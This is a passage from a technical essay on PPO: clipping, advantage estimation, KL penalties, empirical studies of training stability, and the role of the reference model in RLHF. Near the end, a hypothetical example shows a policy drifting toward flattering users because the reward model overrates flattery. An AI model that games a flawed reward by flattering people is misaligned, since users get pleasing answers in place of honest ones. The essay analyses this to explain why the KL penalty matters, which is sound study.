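The last row also shows that, unlike the bound in TRPO's theory, PPO's clipped objective is not a lower bound on performance. At q = 1, the clipped estimate is 0.25, but the true return is 0. Schulman and colleagues describe the clipped objective as a pessimistic bound, and it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate, but that surrogate may itself be far too high.

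Keeping ratios near 1 nevertheless has a theoretical justification. Total variation, another measure of the difference between two policies, is half the sum of the absolute changes in their action probabilities. As Xie and colleagues explain, it also equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over actions drawn from the old policy, and one version of the performance bound uses total variation instead of KL divergence. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation could not exceed 0.1, and clipping would act as a kind of trust region. But the objective only removes the incentive to leave this range, so the policy can still leave it.

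### The training loop

One iteration of PPO consists of four stages:

1. The current policy becomes the old policy and runs in N parallel copies of the environment for T steps each. The program stores the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability that the old policy gave each action.
2. The program uses the critic to estimate an advantage for each of the NT samples.
3. It divides the samples into minibatches, which are smaller groups of M samples. For each minibatch it recomputes the action probabilities under the current policy, forms the ratios and takes a gradient step. One pass through all the minibatches is an epoch, and the program makes K such passes.
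4. It discards the batch and starts again with the updated policy.

With 2,048 samples, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, PPO takes 320 gradient steps where the basic method would take one. The stored probabilities and estimated advantages stay fixed during these steps. The samples become more stale with each step, and the ratio corrects only for the change in action probabilities.

The advantages usually come from generalised advantage estimation, which blends estimates that look different distances ahead. Let δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) be the one-step estimate from the critic. The blended estimate is

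Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …,

up to the end of the collected segment. With λ = 0 it relies on the critic after a single step. With λ = 1 it uses all the rewards in the segment and consults the critic only for what lies beyond. When the thermostat switched on and then mistakenly off, the two one-step estimates were +0.75 and −0.50. The first action's advantage is therefore +0.75 with λ = 0, +0.25 with λ = 1 and +0.50 with λ = 0.5. A lower λ reduces the noise from later actions but makes the estimate more dependent on the critic.

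The critic learns from the same batch by minimising the squared error of its predictions. If the policy and the critic share a network, the program combines their objectives into one:

L_CLIP − c₁ × (critic's squared error) + c₂ × entropy.

Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. Rewarding it discourages the policy from settling on one action too early. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ set the relative weights of the three terms.

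Since the old policy changes with each batch, clipping restrains each iteration separately and sets no limit on the total change during training. If an action's probability rises by the full 20% in each of ten successive iterations, it ends up about six times as high as at the start.

*Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) describes PPO as two nested loops. The inner loop takes many gradient steps to produce a proposed change in the parameters. The outer loop applies all of that change, which amounts to a learning rate of 1. In this view, ε affects both how reliable the proposed change is and how far the policy moves. Tan and colleagues separated these effects by multiplying the proposed change by a constant. Compared with a heavily tuned PPO, tuning that constant improved results by 5–10% in two of three groups of simulated tasks and made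 no improvement in the third. Applying the full change is therefore a convention and not always the best choice.

### The adaptive-KL variant

The PPO paper also offers a version without clipping, which subtracts a penalty from the surrogate:

E_old[ ρA − κ KL(old ‖ new) ].

The weight κ is difficult to choose in advance because one weight rarely suits different tasks, or even different stages of the same task. TRPO had adopted a fixed limit for this reason. PPO's adaptive version adjusts κ after completing all the epochs on each batch. The program measures the average KL divergence, then halves κ if the divergence is below a target divided by 1.5 or doubles κ if it is above 1.5 times the target.

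With a target of 0.01, for example, a divergence below about 0.0067 halves the weight, a divergence above 0.015 doubles it, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. Schulman and colleagues chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by rule of thumb and found that the results were not very sensitive to them. The starting value of κ also matters little, because a few doublings or halvings correct it.

The new weight applies only to the next batch. If an update overshoots, as Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw, the program still accepts the new policy and restrains the next update more strongly. The adaptive penalty did somewhat worse than clipping in their experiments, which is partly why "PPO" usually means the clipped version.

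### A misleading sample reused five times

The misleading sample from the previous section shows what clipping adds to the ratio. It is one draw of the bad action, with an estimated advantage of +5. The program now uses a learning rate of 0.1 and takes five plain gradient steps on this sample. The table gives the probability of the good action after each step under three objectives.

| Steps taken | log π · A | ρA, unclipped | Clipped, ε = 0.2 |
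|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.85 |

The first step is the same in all three columns. It raises the probability of the bad action from 0.10 to about 0.148, so the action's ratio becomes 1.48. Since the advantage is positive and the ratio exceeds 1.2, the clipped objective has no gradient, and the remaining four steps change nothing.

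Without clipping, repeated updates do more harm with the ratio than with the basic method's objective. The gradient of ρA is ρ times the gradient of A log π, so each step that makes the bad action more probable also gives the next step more weight. By the fifth step, the weight is more than seven times its original value. Correcting for the change in action probabilities therefore does not make repeated updates safe, and in this example only the clip provides protection.

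Even here the clip acts late, because the first step lowered the probability of the good action to 0.85, past the 0.88 that corresponds to a ratio of 1.2. The calculation also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, so the parameters can keep moving for a while after the current gradient falls to zero.

### How a policy can leave the clip range

The first step on a batch is always unclipped, because every ratio starts at 1. With a learning rate of 1, PPO therefore makes the same jump as the basic method and lowers the good action's probability from 0.90 to about 0.09. The bad action's ratio rises to about 9.1, and clipping then removes the sample's gradient, so the remaining steps on it do not change the policy. The policy can recover only after new data is collected.

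A KL penalty does not restrain the first step either, because the divergence has zero slope at the old policy. The penalty can pull the policy back on later steps, but only if its weight κ is large enough to outweigh the misleading sample. In this example, κ would have to be more than about 5.

A sample's ratio can also move further outside the range after its own gradient has become zero, because other samples still change the same parameters. Suppose the learning rate is again 0.1 and the batch also contains one draw of the good action with a misleading advantage of −2. If the program adds the two gradients, the first step again lowers the good action's probability to about 0.85. The bad action is now outside its range and contributes no gradient, but the good action's ratio is about 0.94, so its negative advantage keeps lowering its probability. After roughly twenty more steps, that probability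 reaches 0.72, where the ratio is 0.8 and the gradient becomes zero. This is a 20% fall for the good action, but because the bad action was rare, its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.28, a ratio of 2.8.

In a neural network, samples from quite different states also affect one another in this way. Xie and colleagues argue that clipped samples accumulate as training on a batch proceeds, and that the remaining samples may push them further outside the clip range. Tan and colleagues note that the clipped objective has no formal trust region and that a policy can move irreversibly far beyond the clip range. The objective does not prevent this, but how often it happens in real training has to be measured.

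PPO also computes ratios only for the actions in the batch. Suppose a state has three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave that action at 0.5 while cutting the third almost to zero. The first action's ratio would be 1, but the KL divergence would grow without limit as the third probability approached zero. Xie and colleagues cite a general proof that bounding the ratio of one sample does not bound the divergence. They point out that this is an extreme case, and that a large batch represents the change more completely.

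Their own proposal is to replace clipping with

ρA − ( |A| / 2ε ) (ρ − 1)².

For a positive advantage this expression peaks at ρ = 1 + ε, and for a negative one at ρ = 1 − ε. If a sample's ρ overshoots the peak, the gradient pulls it back. In the five-step example, the second step would raise the good action's probability from 0.85 to 0.93. The expression peaks at 0.88, so a learning rate that is too high can still cause overshooting. The new term also doesn't restrain the first step, because its slope is zero at ρ = 1.

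### When PPO reduces to the basic policy gradient

If PPO takes only one gradient step, using the whole batch, its update is exactly that of the basic policy gradient. Before that step the current policy equals the old policy, so every ρ is 1. All the ratios lie inside the clip range, the two terms in the minimum are equal, and small changes in θ do not alter this. The gradient of the clipped objective is then

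∇L_CLIP = E_old[ ∇ρ · A ]
= E_old[ (∇π_θ / π_old) · A ]
= E_old[ ∇ log π_θ · A ],

where the last line follows because π_θ = π_old at this point. This is the gradient of the basic method. The value of ε has no effect on it.

Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022), in *A2C is a special case of PPO*, checked the result in working code. They trained both algorithms on CartPole, a task in which a cart must balance a pole, using the implementations in the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library. To make the two programs equivalent, they gave PPO the same optimiser and learning rate as A2C, and set it to collect five steps at a time and take one full-batch gradient step. They also set λ = 1 and turned off advantage rescaling and a separate clipping rule for the critic.

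Huang and colleagues trained both models for 3,000 steps with the same random seed, then compared them by adding up the weights in each part of the networks. All twelve sums agreed to four decimal places. Equal sums do not prove that every weight is equal, but the derivation predicts identical models, and twelve sums seem unlikely to match by accident.

Huang and colleagues point out that, given this result, anyone who compares PPO with A2C is comparing two configurations of PPO. Their standard settings differ in much more than clipping. For simulated robots, for instance, PPO usually collects 2,048 steps at a time and A2C collects five. If PPO does better, the larger batch, the optimiser or the advantage estimates might be responsible.

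The equivalence holds only for a single step on the full batch, so setting K = 1 is not sufficient. With four minibatches in one epoch, the first step uses ratios of 1, but the policy has already changed by the time of the other three. Suppose a batch contains two copies of the misleading sample from the five-step example, each in its own minibatch. The step on the first copy moves the bad action's ratio to 1.48, which is outside the range, so the second copy contributes nothing even though it has not been used before.

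## Whether PPO is more stable in robot control and games

In small worked examples, clipping sometimes protects a policy and sometimes acts too late, but such examples can't establish how often either happens when a large network learns a difficult task. Most of the evidence on that comes from experiments with simulated robots and Atari video games, and researchers did not all mean the same thing by "stable".

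### Four meanings of "stable"

Training is stable, in the everyday sense, if a policy that has learned to walk does not suddenly lose that ability. The loss would appear as a drop in the learning curve, which plots reward against the amount of experience.

A method can also be stable across random seeds. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, so it affects the initial network and the actions the policy samples. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different policies, and measuring this spread takes many runs.

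Other researchers call a method stable if it works well over a wide range of hyperparameters, and on many tasks without retuning. Hyperparameters are the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, ε or the number of epochs.

A method can also be called stable if no update changes the policy by more than a limited amount, as measured by probability ratios or KL divergence.

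A method may have one of these properties without the others. With a learning rate close to zero, updates are tiny and no policy collapses, but no policy learns much. A method might give the same good result with every seed at one learning rate and fail with every seed at twice that rate. Most experiments report average reward, which measures none of the four properties directly. A low average can come from collapses, a few unlucky seeds, a badly chosen setting or slow learning.

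### Clipping and repeated use of a batch

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO's objective on seven tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulated robots had to balance pendulums, reach for a target, swim, hop, walk or run. The researchers trained each policy for a million steps and used three random seeds per task, for a total of 21 runs per setting. A run's score was its average total reward over the last 100 episodes, rescaled for each task so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1.

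| Objective | Average score at each setting |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), 0.82 (ε = 0.2), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (target 0.01), 0.71 (target 0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 (κ = 0.3), 0.71 (κ = 1), 0.72 (κ = 3), 0.69 (κ = 10) |

Every version in the table took 320 gradient steps on each batch, so the score of −0.39 shows the effect of reusing a batch many times without restraint. The basic policy gradient was not part of this comparison. Schulman and colleagues also tried repeated steps on the basic method's objective, log π · A, and mention that it did about as badly or worse, but they give no figures.

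The researchers also did not tune the unrestrained version. They searched over ε and the KL penalty settings, but kept the learning rate at 0.0003 and the number of epochs at ten throughout. A lower learning rate or fewer epochs might have improved the unrestrained version's results a good deal.

The overall score is negative because of one task, the half cheetah (a two-legged running robot), on which the unrestrained version scored far below a random policy. The overall score is an average over seven tasks, so the half cheetah score must have been about −2.7 if the other six averaged 0, and about −5.7 if they averaged 0.5. The published average is consistent with either case, so it is good evidence of a severe failure on the half cheetah but weak evidence about performance on the other tasks.

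All the versions that limited the update size scored between 0.62 and 0.82, so having some limit mattered much more than which kind was used. The gap of 0.08 between the best clipped version and the best adaptive penalty is based on three seeds per task, and the paper gives no measure of spread for it. The clipped version's score stayed at 0.70 or above when ε was tripled from 0.1 to 0.3, which is mildly encouraging evidence that it tolerates different settings.

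Another experiment came closer to comparing PPO with the basic method because it included A2C and the vanilla policy gradient with an adaptive step size. It also included TRPO and the cross-entropy method, which searches for good policies without using gradients. PPO did better than all of them on almost every robot task. Schulman and colleagues used tuned versions of the competing methods, but they ran PPO with the value of ε that had scored best in their previous comparison. The methods also differed in more than their objectives, so PPO's lead can't be credited to clipping alone.

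### Forty-nine Atari games

For Atari, Schulman and colleagues trained PPO for three epochs per batch instead of ten. Each batch had 1,024 samples, split into minibatches of 256, so PPO took 12 gradient steps per batch. They also reduced the clip range steadily from 0.1 to zero during training. They compared PPO with A2C and with ACER, an actor-critic method that stores past experience and reuses it for learning. They ran each method three times on each game, for 10 million steps per run, and counted the method with the highest average score as the winner for that game.

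| Measure | PPO | ACER | A2C | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward over all of training | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward over the last 100 episodes | 19 | 28 | 1 | 1 |

PPO won most often when scores were averaged over all of training, a measure that favours fast learning. By the end of training, ACER was ahead in more games. Overall, the paper concludes that PPO performs about as well as ACER and is much simpler.

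A2C's single win on each measure understates its performance, because a win required beating two other algorithms. Comparing only the published final scores of PPO and A2C, PPO won in 40 games, lost in eight and tied in one. Several of the wide margins come from games in which A2C barely started to learn. In Enduro, a racing game, A2C averaged 0 and PPO 758, and in Freeway the scores were 0 and 32.5. A policy that never learned to score cannot have collapsed, so PPO's advantage in such games, though real, may be due less to avoiding ruinous updates than to exploration or learning more from each batch.

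### Code-level optimisations

Programs that implement PPO contain many details that its published description leaves out or barely mentions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, counted nine in OpenAI's standard code and called them code-level optimisations:

- The program divides rewards by a running estimate of their spread and cuts off extreme values.
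- It rescales the observations that the network receives to have mean zero and variance one, and cuts off extremes there too.
- It gives the networks special initial weights and uses the hyperbolic tangent as the function between layers.
- It lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks, limits the total length of each gradient, and clips changes in the critic's predictions much as PPO clips probability ratios.

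None of these changes is specific to PPO, and most could be added to any policy gradient method. Engstrom and colleagues tested four of the changes in all 16 combinations: clipping the critic, scaling rewards, changing the initial weights and lowering the learning rate during training. For each combination, they searched for the best starting learning rate and trained a walking robot (Walker2d) and a humanoid with five seeds. Every change except clipping the critic had a large effect and was necessary for PPO to reach the highest rewards found in the search.

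If PPO had the optimisations and TRPO did not, it was unclear whether PPO did better in earlier comparisons because of the algorithm itself or because of the optimisations. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained both methods with and without the optimisations, using at least 80 policies for each average.

| Task | PPO, with optimisations | PPO, without | TRPO, with optimisations | TRPO, without |
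|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3292 | 2735 | 3050 | 2791 |
| Hopper | 2513 | 2142 | 2466 | 2043 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 674 | 1030 | 586 |

On Hopper, standard PPO leads plain TRPO by 470, but the lead falls to 47 when both methods have the optimisations. The same change cuts PPO's lead on Walker2d from 501 to 242 and turns its lead of 220 on Humanoid into a deficit of 224.

Engstrom and colleagues summarised the table with two measures. They measured the algorithm's effect as the larger of the two absolute differences between PPO and TRPO, with and without the optimisations. They measured the code's effect as the larger of the changes that the optimisations made to PPO and to TRPO. The algorithm's effect was 242 on Walker2d, 99 on Hopper and 224 on Humanoid, compared with 557, 421 and 444 for the code. Taking absolute values hides that the 224 on Humanoid was in TRPO's favour.

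Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of optimisations for TRPO and let its KL limit change during training, but used OpenAI's standard combination for PPO. TRPO's win on Humanoid might have been smaller after an equal search. But the main result doesn't depend on that win, because the optimisations also raised PPO's own average reward by 17% on Hopper and about 20% on the other two tasks.

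### PPO without clipping

The same researchers then removed clipping from PPO, kept its ten epochs per batch and searched again for good settings. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the average reward in brackets.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3292 [3157, 3426] | 2513 [2391, 2632] | 806 [785, 827] |
| No clipping, tuned optimisations | 2867 [2701, 3024] | 2371 [2316, 2424] | 831 [798, 869] |
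| Clipping, no optimisations | 2735 [2602, 2866] | 2142 [2008, 2279] | 674 [656, 695] |

Without clipping, average reward was 13% lower on Walker2d, 6% lower on Hopper and 3% higher on Humanoid. The intervals overlap on Hopper and Humanoid but not on Walker2d. On all three tasks, the version with only the optimisations had a higher average reward than the version with only clipping, although the difference on Walker2d is small compared with the uncertainty. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that PPO can perform well without clipping.

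They also acknowledged that they searched more widely for the version without clipping than for PPO. They searched over the same settings for both, but for the version without clipping they also searched over combinations of code-level optimisations, because it had no standard combination. They noted that an equally wide search might improve PPO further. In principle, PPO could always at least match the other version, since a huge ε turns clipping off. They turned it off themselves by setting ε to 10³².

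The chosen settings help to explain how the policies still worked without the clip, because they restrained the updates in other ways. The learning rate for the policy was 0.00007 on Walker2d, against 0.0004 for standard PPO. On Hopper it was a fifth of PPO's rate, and on Humanoid less than a seventh. The search also selected a limit on the length of the gradient, which the listed settings for standard PPO appear to omit. The missing clip is probably not the whole reason for the low learning rates, because PPO with clipping but without the optimisations also did best at lower rates than standard PPO.

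These results seem hard to reconcile with the −0.39 of 2017, since both experiments took ten passes over batches of 2,048 samples without clipping. One likely reason is the difference in tuning. Another likely reason is that Engstrom and colleagues did not include the half cheetah, the task on which the unclipped version had failed badly.

Their results provide little information about the spread across seeds, because a confidence interval for an average also depends on the number of runs. Without clipping, the intervals were wider on Walker2d and Humanoid but less than half as wide on Hopper. If clipping made results more consistent across seeds, the pattern would probably be clearer.

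### How far the policy actually moves

Engstrom and colleagues also measured the size of the updates on Humanoid, recording the largest probability ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies at regular intervals during training. PPO's largest ratios were consistently above 1 + ε, with and without the code-level optimisations. The average KL divergence still stayed under control in both versions, compared with the limit of 0.07 set for TRPO. The results were nearly the same for states and actions not used in the update.

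These findings are compatible, because the largest ratio belongs to a single sample, while the KL figure is an average over states. But they mean that PPO kept its updates small without keeping its ratios inside the clip range, so something other than the clip must have contributed. Engstrom and colleagues suspect the optimiser and its settings, because the first gradient step on each batch is always unclipped. Consistent with this, the KL divergence rose throughout training without the code-level optimisations but peaked about halfway and then fell with them, although the clipped objective was the same in both cases.

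All these policies used well-tuned settings and small networks with two hidden layers. Xie and colleagues tested PPO with deeper networks, keeping everything else the same. They trained policies with three and seven layers on six robot tasks, using five seeds. They measured how far the policy moved by averaging |ρ − 1| over a batch, and recorded the highest average reached during training.

With three layers, this value stayed below 0.23 on four tasks, close to the usual clip range of 0.2, but exceeded 2,500 on the other two. With seven layers, it rose above 100 on every task and above 4,000 on one. Average reward fell on all six tasks, by 13% to 81%. An average ratio in the hundreds or thousands is far outside a clip range of 0.2, so clipping failed to bound the updates in these runs.

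Xie and colleagues trained the same networks with their own objective, which pulls samples back after they overshoot. The deviation stayed below 0.2 in every case, and the seven-layer policies scored higher than the three-layer ones on five of the six tasks. With three layers, however, PPO scored higher than the new method on three of the six, so keeping the ratios close to 1 did not by itself produce a better policy.

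The maximum recorded for the deep networks over all of training could reflect one bad batch, although the fall in reward suggests that the damage lasted. More importantly, Xie and colleagues deliberately did not adjust the learning rate or other settings when they added layers. A practitioner would probably lower the learning rate, and PPO might then recover. The experiment shows that PPO's settings do not reliably work on a deeper network, and that clipping does not make up for poorly chosen settings. On Atari games with a much larger network, the ratios still left the clipping range when Xie and colleagues reduced ε to 0.1.

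### Six objectives in one program

Comparisons between separately written programs mix the effect of an objective with that of the surrounding code. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) avoided this by building a single program with more than 50 adjustable choices. They trained over 250,000 policies on five MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid.

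One part of the study compared six objectives, including PPO's clipped objective and the basic log π · A. For each, the researchers drew many random combinations of the objective's own settings, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. They scored each combination by its average reward throughout training, which favours fast learning, and took the median of three seeds. They then compared the objectives by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the result one would expect from trying 20 random combinations and keeping the best.

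PPO performed best on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. When each objective had its best settings, PPO still led on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks, and was among the best on the others. Ant and Humanoid were not in the benchmark for which OpenAI had chosen PPO's settings, so it is less likely that PPO won only because the defaults suited it. However, the program's remaining settings were close to PPO's defaults.

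The basic policy gradient objective and V-trace did worse than the other four objectives on all five tasks. V-trace weights each sample by its probability ratio, up to a cap. The cap limits a sample's weight but never removes its gradient, so V-trace resembles PPO without clipping. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute both weaker results to data becoming stale within an iteration, either because training makes several passes over the data or because a large batch is split into many minibatches. The other four objectives all discouraged the policy from moving too far from the one that collected the data.

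This is stronger evidence for limiting update size than the 2017 comparison, because learning rates were also tuned for the other objectives. But it concerns the basic objective in a training loop designed to reuse data. The study was not intended to rank the methods in general and, by its own account, some of the objectives were designed for other conditions. V-trace, for example, was meant for only slightly stale data.

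The study also confirmed that implementation details strongly affect performance. Initialising the policy's last layer with smaller weights raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. Rescaling observations was crucial on every task except Hopper. Clipping the critic's predictions, a feature of OpenAI's own PPO code, hurt performance at every threshold tried. Adding a KL penalty to the clipped objective brought no clear benefit outside HalfCheetah. The researchers suspect that the penalty was redundant because clipping already limited the size of updates.

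Recomputing the advantages with the updated critic before each epoch, instead of once per batch, gave the best results of the variants tested, so at least some of the trouble with reusing data comes from old advantage estimates, which clipping does not correct.

### How much tuning PPO needs

The PPO paper names robustness, meaning success on many problems without tuning, as one of its goals. The evidence that PPO achieves this is mixed. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 worked reasonably well on all five tasks, and they recommend starting at 0.25. But when they drew all the program's settings at random, the policies made little if any progress. PPO may tolerate changes to ε much better than changes to all the settings at once.

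More recent experiments with ε are consistent with this. *PPO in the Fisher-Rao geometry* (2025) compares clipping with a new penalty of adjustable strength. On Walker2d, the new method did noticeably worse than PPO until the researchers made the penalty about ten times stronger, so they judged PPO to be less sensitive to ε than their method was to the penalty. An extreme value of ε can still stop learning. In *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), a simulated robot had to search buildings for a given kind of object. It succeeded 78.3% of the time after training with ε = 0.2, but learning stagnated with ε = 0.001, which limits updates much more tightly.

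Henderson and colleagues found that PPO with Adam worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. They also varied momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. On some tasks, PPO's reward stayed within 20% of the best across all the momentum values they tried, whereas A2C depended more on a value near 0.9. They could not tell whether clipping was responsible, because PPO also collected longer stretches of experience.

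Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a direct measure of how much a method depends on tuning:

sensitivity = (average score with the best settings for each task) − (best average score of any single setting).

Suppose setting A scores 1.0 on running and 0.2 on swimming, setting B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and setting C scores 0.7 on both. Choosing the best setting for each task gives an average of 0.95. The best single setting is C, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is the difference, 0.25. A method with zero sensitivity has one setting that is best on every task.

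Adkins and colleagues trained variants of PPO more than 4.3 million times on simulated robots. Some settings that did well on the half cheetah did poorly on a swimming robot. They focused on how PPO programs rescale observations, advantages and the critic's targets, because many people believe rescaling makes tuning easier. The kinds of rescaling that improved tuned performance also made PPO more sensitive to its settings. The other kinds had little effect on performance or sensitivity. Some of the improvement that code-level optimisations make to PPO's best scores may therefore depend on tuning for each task. They did not test other methods or remove the clip, so their results do not show whether PPO is more or less sensitive than the basic policy gradient.

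The best settings for PPO can vary widely between tasks. Tan and colleagues tuned their PPO baseline with 500 trials on each of 14 tasks. The best ε ranged from 0.10 to 0.34, the best number of epochs from 2 to 16, and the best learning rate for the policy from 0.00003 to 0.0009. Some of this variation may not matter, because a different value might have scored almost as well.

Their experiments also cast doubt on the idea that smaller updates are better in themselves. On 11 of the 14 tasks, the policy learned best when PPO's updates were multiplied by a constant above 1, which was as high as 2.3 on one task. On Ant and HalfCheetah, halving the updates worked best.

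### What clipping adds when tuning is equal

The experiments that remove clipping are biased in opposite directions. Schulman and colleagues kept the learning rate and number of epochs fixed, which favours the clipped version. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) has the same limitation. Its image generator trained more steadily and reached higher rewards with clipping than without, but both versions shared one configuration. Engstrom and colleagues gave the unclipped version a wider hyperparameter search than standard PPO, which favours the unclipped version. The benefit of clipping probably lies between the very large difference reported in 2017 and the small ones reported in 2020. Clipping's 13% advantage on Walker2d is notable because it remained even after the wider search for the unclipped version.

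Andrychowicz and colleagues found that V-trace lost to PPO on every task, even though their search covered V-trace's learning rate. Their measure of success could explain much of this apparent conflict with Engstrom and colleagues. They averaged reward over the whole of training, and a policy that needs a learning rate five times lower will usually take longer to improve. They also assumed a modest search of about 20 combinations of settings. An unclipped policy could do well with enough tuning and time and still lose to PPO in this comparison.

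On this reading, clipping mainly lets PPO take larger steps and reuse each batch with less tuning, which is a narrower claim than the usual one that PPO is stable. This is valuable when experience is hard to collect, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that several passes over the data were crucial for learning from limited experience. The ratio measurements are evidence against the claim that clipping reliably bounds an update, and these experiments offer little evidence that it reduces the spread across seeds.

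They also leave the comparison with the basic policy gradient partly unresolved. PPO beat A2C and an adaptive vanilla policy gradient in 2017, but the batches and surrounding code differed. Because A2C is a special case of PPO, a cleaner test could use one program, vary only the number of gradient steps per batch and the clip range, and tune the other settings equally thoroughly in each case. This would separate the benefit of reusing data from the benefit of clipping.

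## The old policy and the reference model in RLHF

In RLHF, PPO compares the current policy with two other versions of the model. The probability ratio ρ, which PPO clips, compares it with the old policy, which changes with every batch. The KL penalty compares it with the reference model, a frozen copy from before RLHF, usually the supervised fine-tuned model.

The two comparisons are easy to confuse because their terms overlap. Lambert calls the old policy a "reference" policy in one passage, but warns beside his PPO code that it is not necessarily the reference policy of the KL penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference model as a trust region, the term that TRPO uses for the neighbourhood of the old policy. Clipping refers to the supervised starting point only during the first batch, when the old policy and the reference model are still the same. The overlapping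 terms make it easy to adopt the common but mistaken belief that clipping keeps a chatbot close to that starting point.

### Where each comparison enters the update

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained their policies on the penalised reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref). For a single answer it can be negative, so an answer that has become less probable than it was under the reference model earns a small bonus.

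Because token probabilities multiply, the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Lambert's example code subtracts each token's share of the penalty from the reward at that token. It then computes the advantages from these penalised rewards before forming and clipping the ratios. The penalty is therefore part of the advantage A, while clipping acts on the ratio ρ that multiplies A.

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.20 under the reference model and 0.40 under the old policy. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.069. If the first gradient step raises the probability to 0.44, ρ is 1.1. The penalty is still 0.069, because the program computed it before that step. If the next step raises the probability to 0.50, ρ is 1.25, and clipping with ε = 0.2 removes the token's gradient if its advantage is positive. When a new batch begins, the old policy's probability is 0.50,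 so ρ starts again at 1, but the penalty has grown to 0.1 × ln 2.5 ≈ 0.092.

### How small updates add up

Clipping restrains each batch's update separately, so small updates can add up. Suppose the reference model opens 1% of its answers by flattering the user, and the reward model mistakenly gives those answers one extra point. For simplicity, suppose also that the choice of whether to flatter is a single action, and that each batch makes flattery more likely but changes the probability of either option by at most 10% of its previous value.

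| Batches | Probability of flattery | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 20 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 40 | 45% | 1.40 |
| 60 | 93% | 4.05 |

Every ratio stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so clipping with ε = 0.2 never removes a gradient. The KL divergence between successive policies never exceeds about 0.005. Real updates are noisier and do not all point the same way, but a consistent error in the reward model pushes the policy in the same direction in every batch. Sixty batches is also a short run compared with the roughly 2,000 that Ziegler and colleagues used for some tasks.

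The reference penalty changes where this drift ends. For a given β, the policy with the highest average penalised reward is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β),

which is the reference model with its probabilities tilted towards high-scoring answers. In the flattery example, this policy flatters 7% of the time with β = 0.5, 60% with β = 0.2 and more than 99% with β = 0.1. At 60%, with β = 0.2, a flattering answer pays a penalty of 0.82 and any other answer earns a bonus of 0.18. Together these cancel the extra point, so flattery no longer has an advantage and the policy stops moving.

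The penalty helps only if β is large enough relative to the reward model's error, and nobody knows the size of that error in advance. The penalty also restrains good changes as much as bad ones. If flattery had been a real improvement, the same β would have held it back just as much.

The penalty keeps answers within the range that the reward model can judge. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that it also keeps the policy where the quality of the language is known to be reasonable. Neither purpose is to limit the size of a single update, and the penalty does that poorly. In the first batch every logarithm in the penalty is zero, so it does nothing to offset a misleading advantage. The penalty can pull the policy back in later batches, whereas clipping can only limit the damage within one batch.

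### The experiments of 2019

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the reference penalty, PPO and human preferences three years before InstructGPT. They tested the combination on four tasks, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

| Task | What the model wrote | Reference penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 24 tokens continuing an excerpt from a book | Adaptive, target KL of 10 |
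| Vivid description | 24 tokens continuing an excerpt from a book | Adaptive, target KL of 6 |
| Reddit posts | A summary of up to 75 tokens | Fixed, β = 0.03 |
| News articles | A summary of up to 75 tokens | Fixed, β = 0.1 |

Human labellers picked the best of four texts, and a reward model was trained on their choices. The reference model was the language model before reinforcement learning. In the main experiments it had not been trained on examples of good answers, unlike the supervised assistant used as the reference model in later RLHF.

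Each run used two million prompt-answer pairs, in batches of 1,024 for the continuations and 512 for the summaries. PPO made four passes over each batch without dividing it into minibatches, so it took four gradient steps per batch, compared with 320 in the robot experiments. The learning rate was about 0.000014 for continuations and half that for summaries. The researchers did not discount rewards and left PPO's other settings at the defaults in OpenAI's code.

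They made the penalty adaptive because runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Their rule was

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2,

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e).

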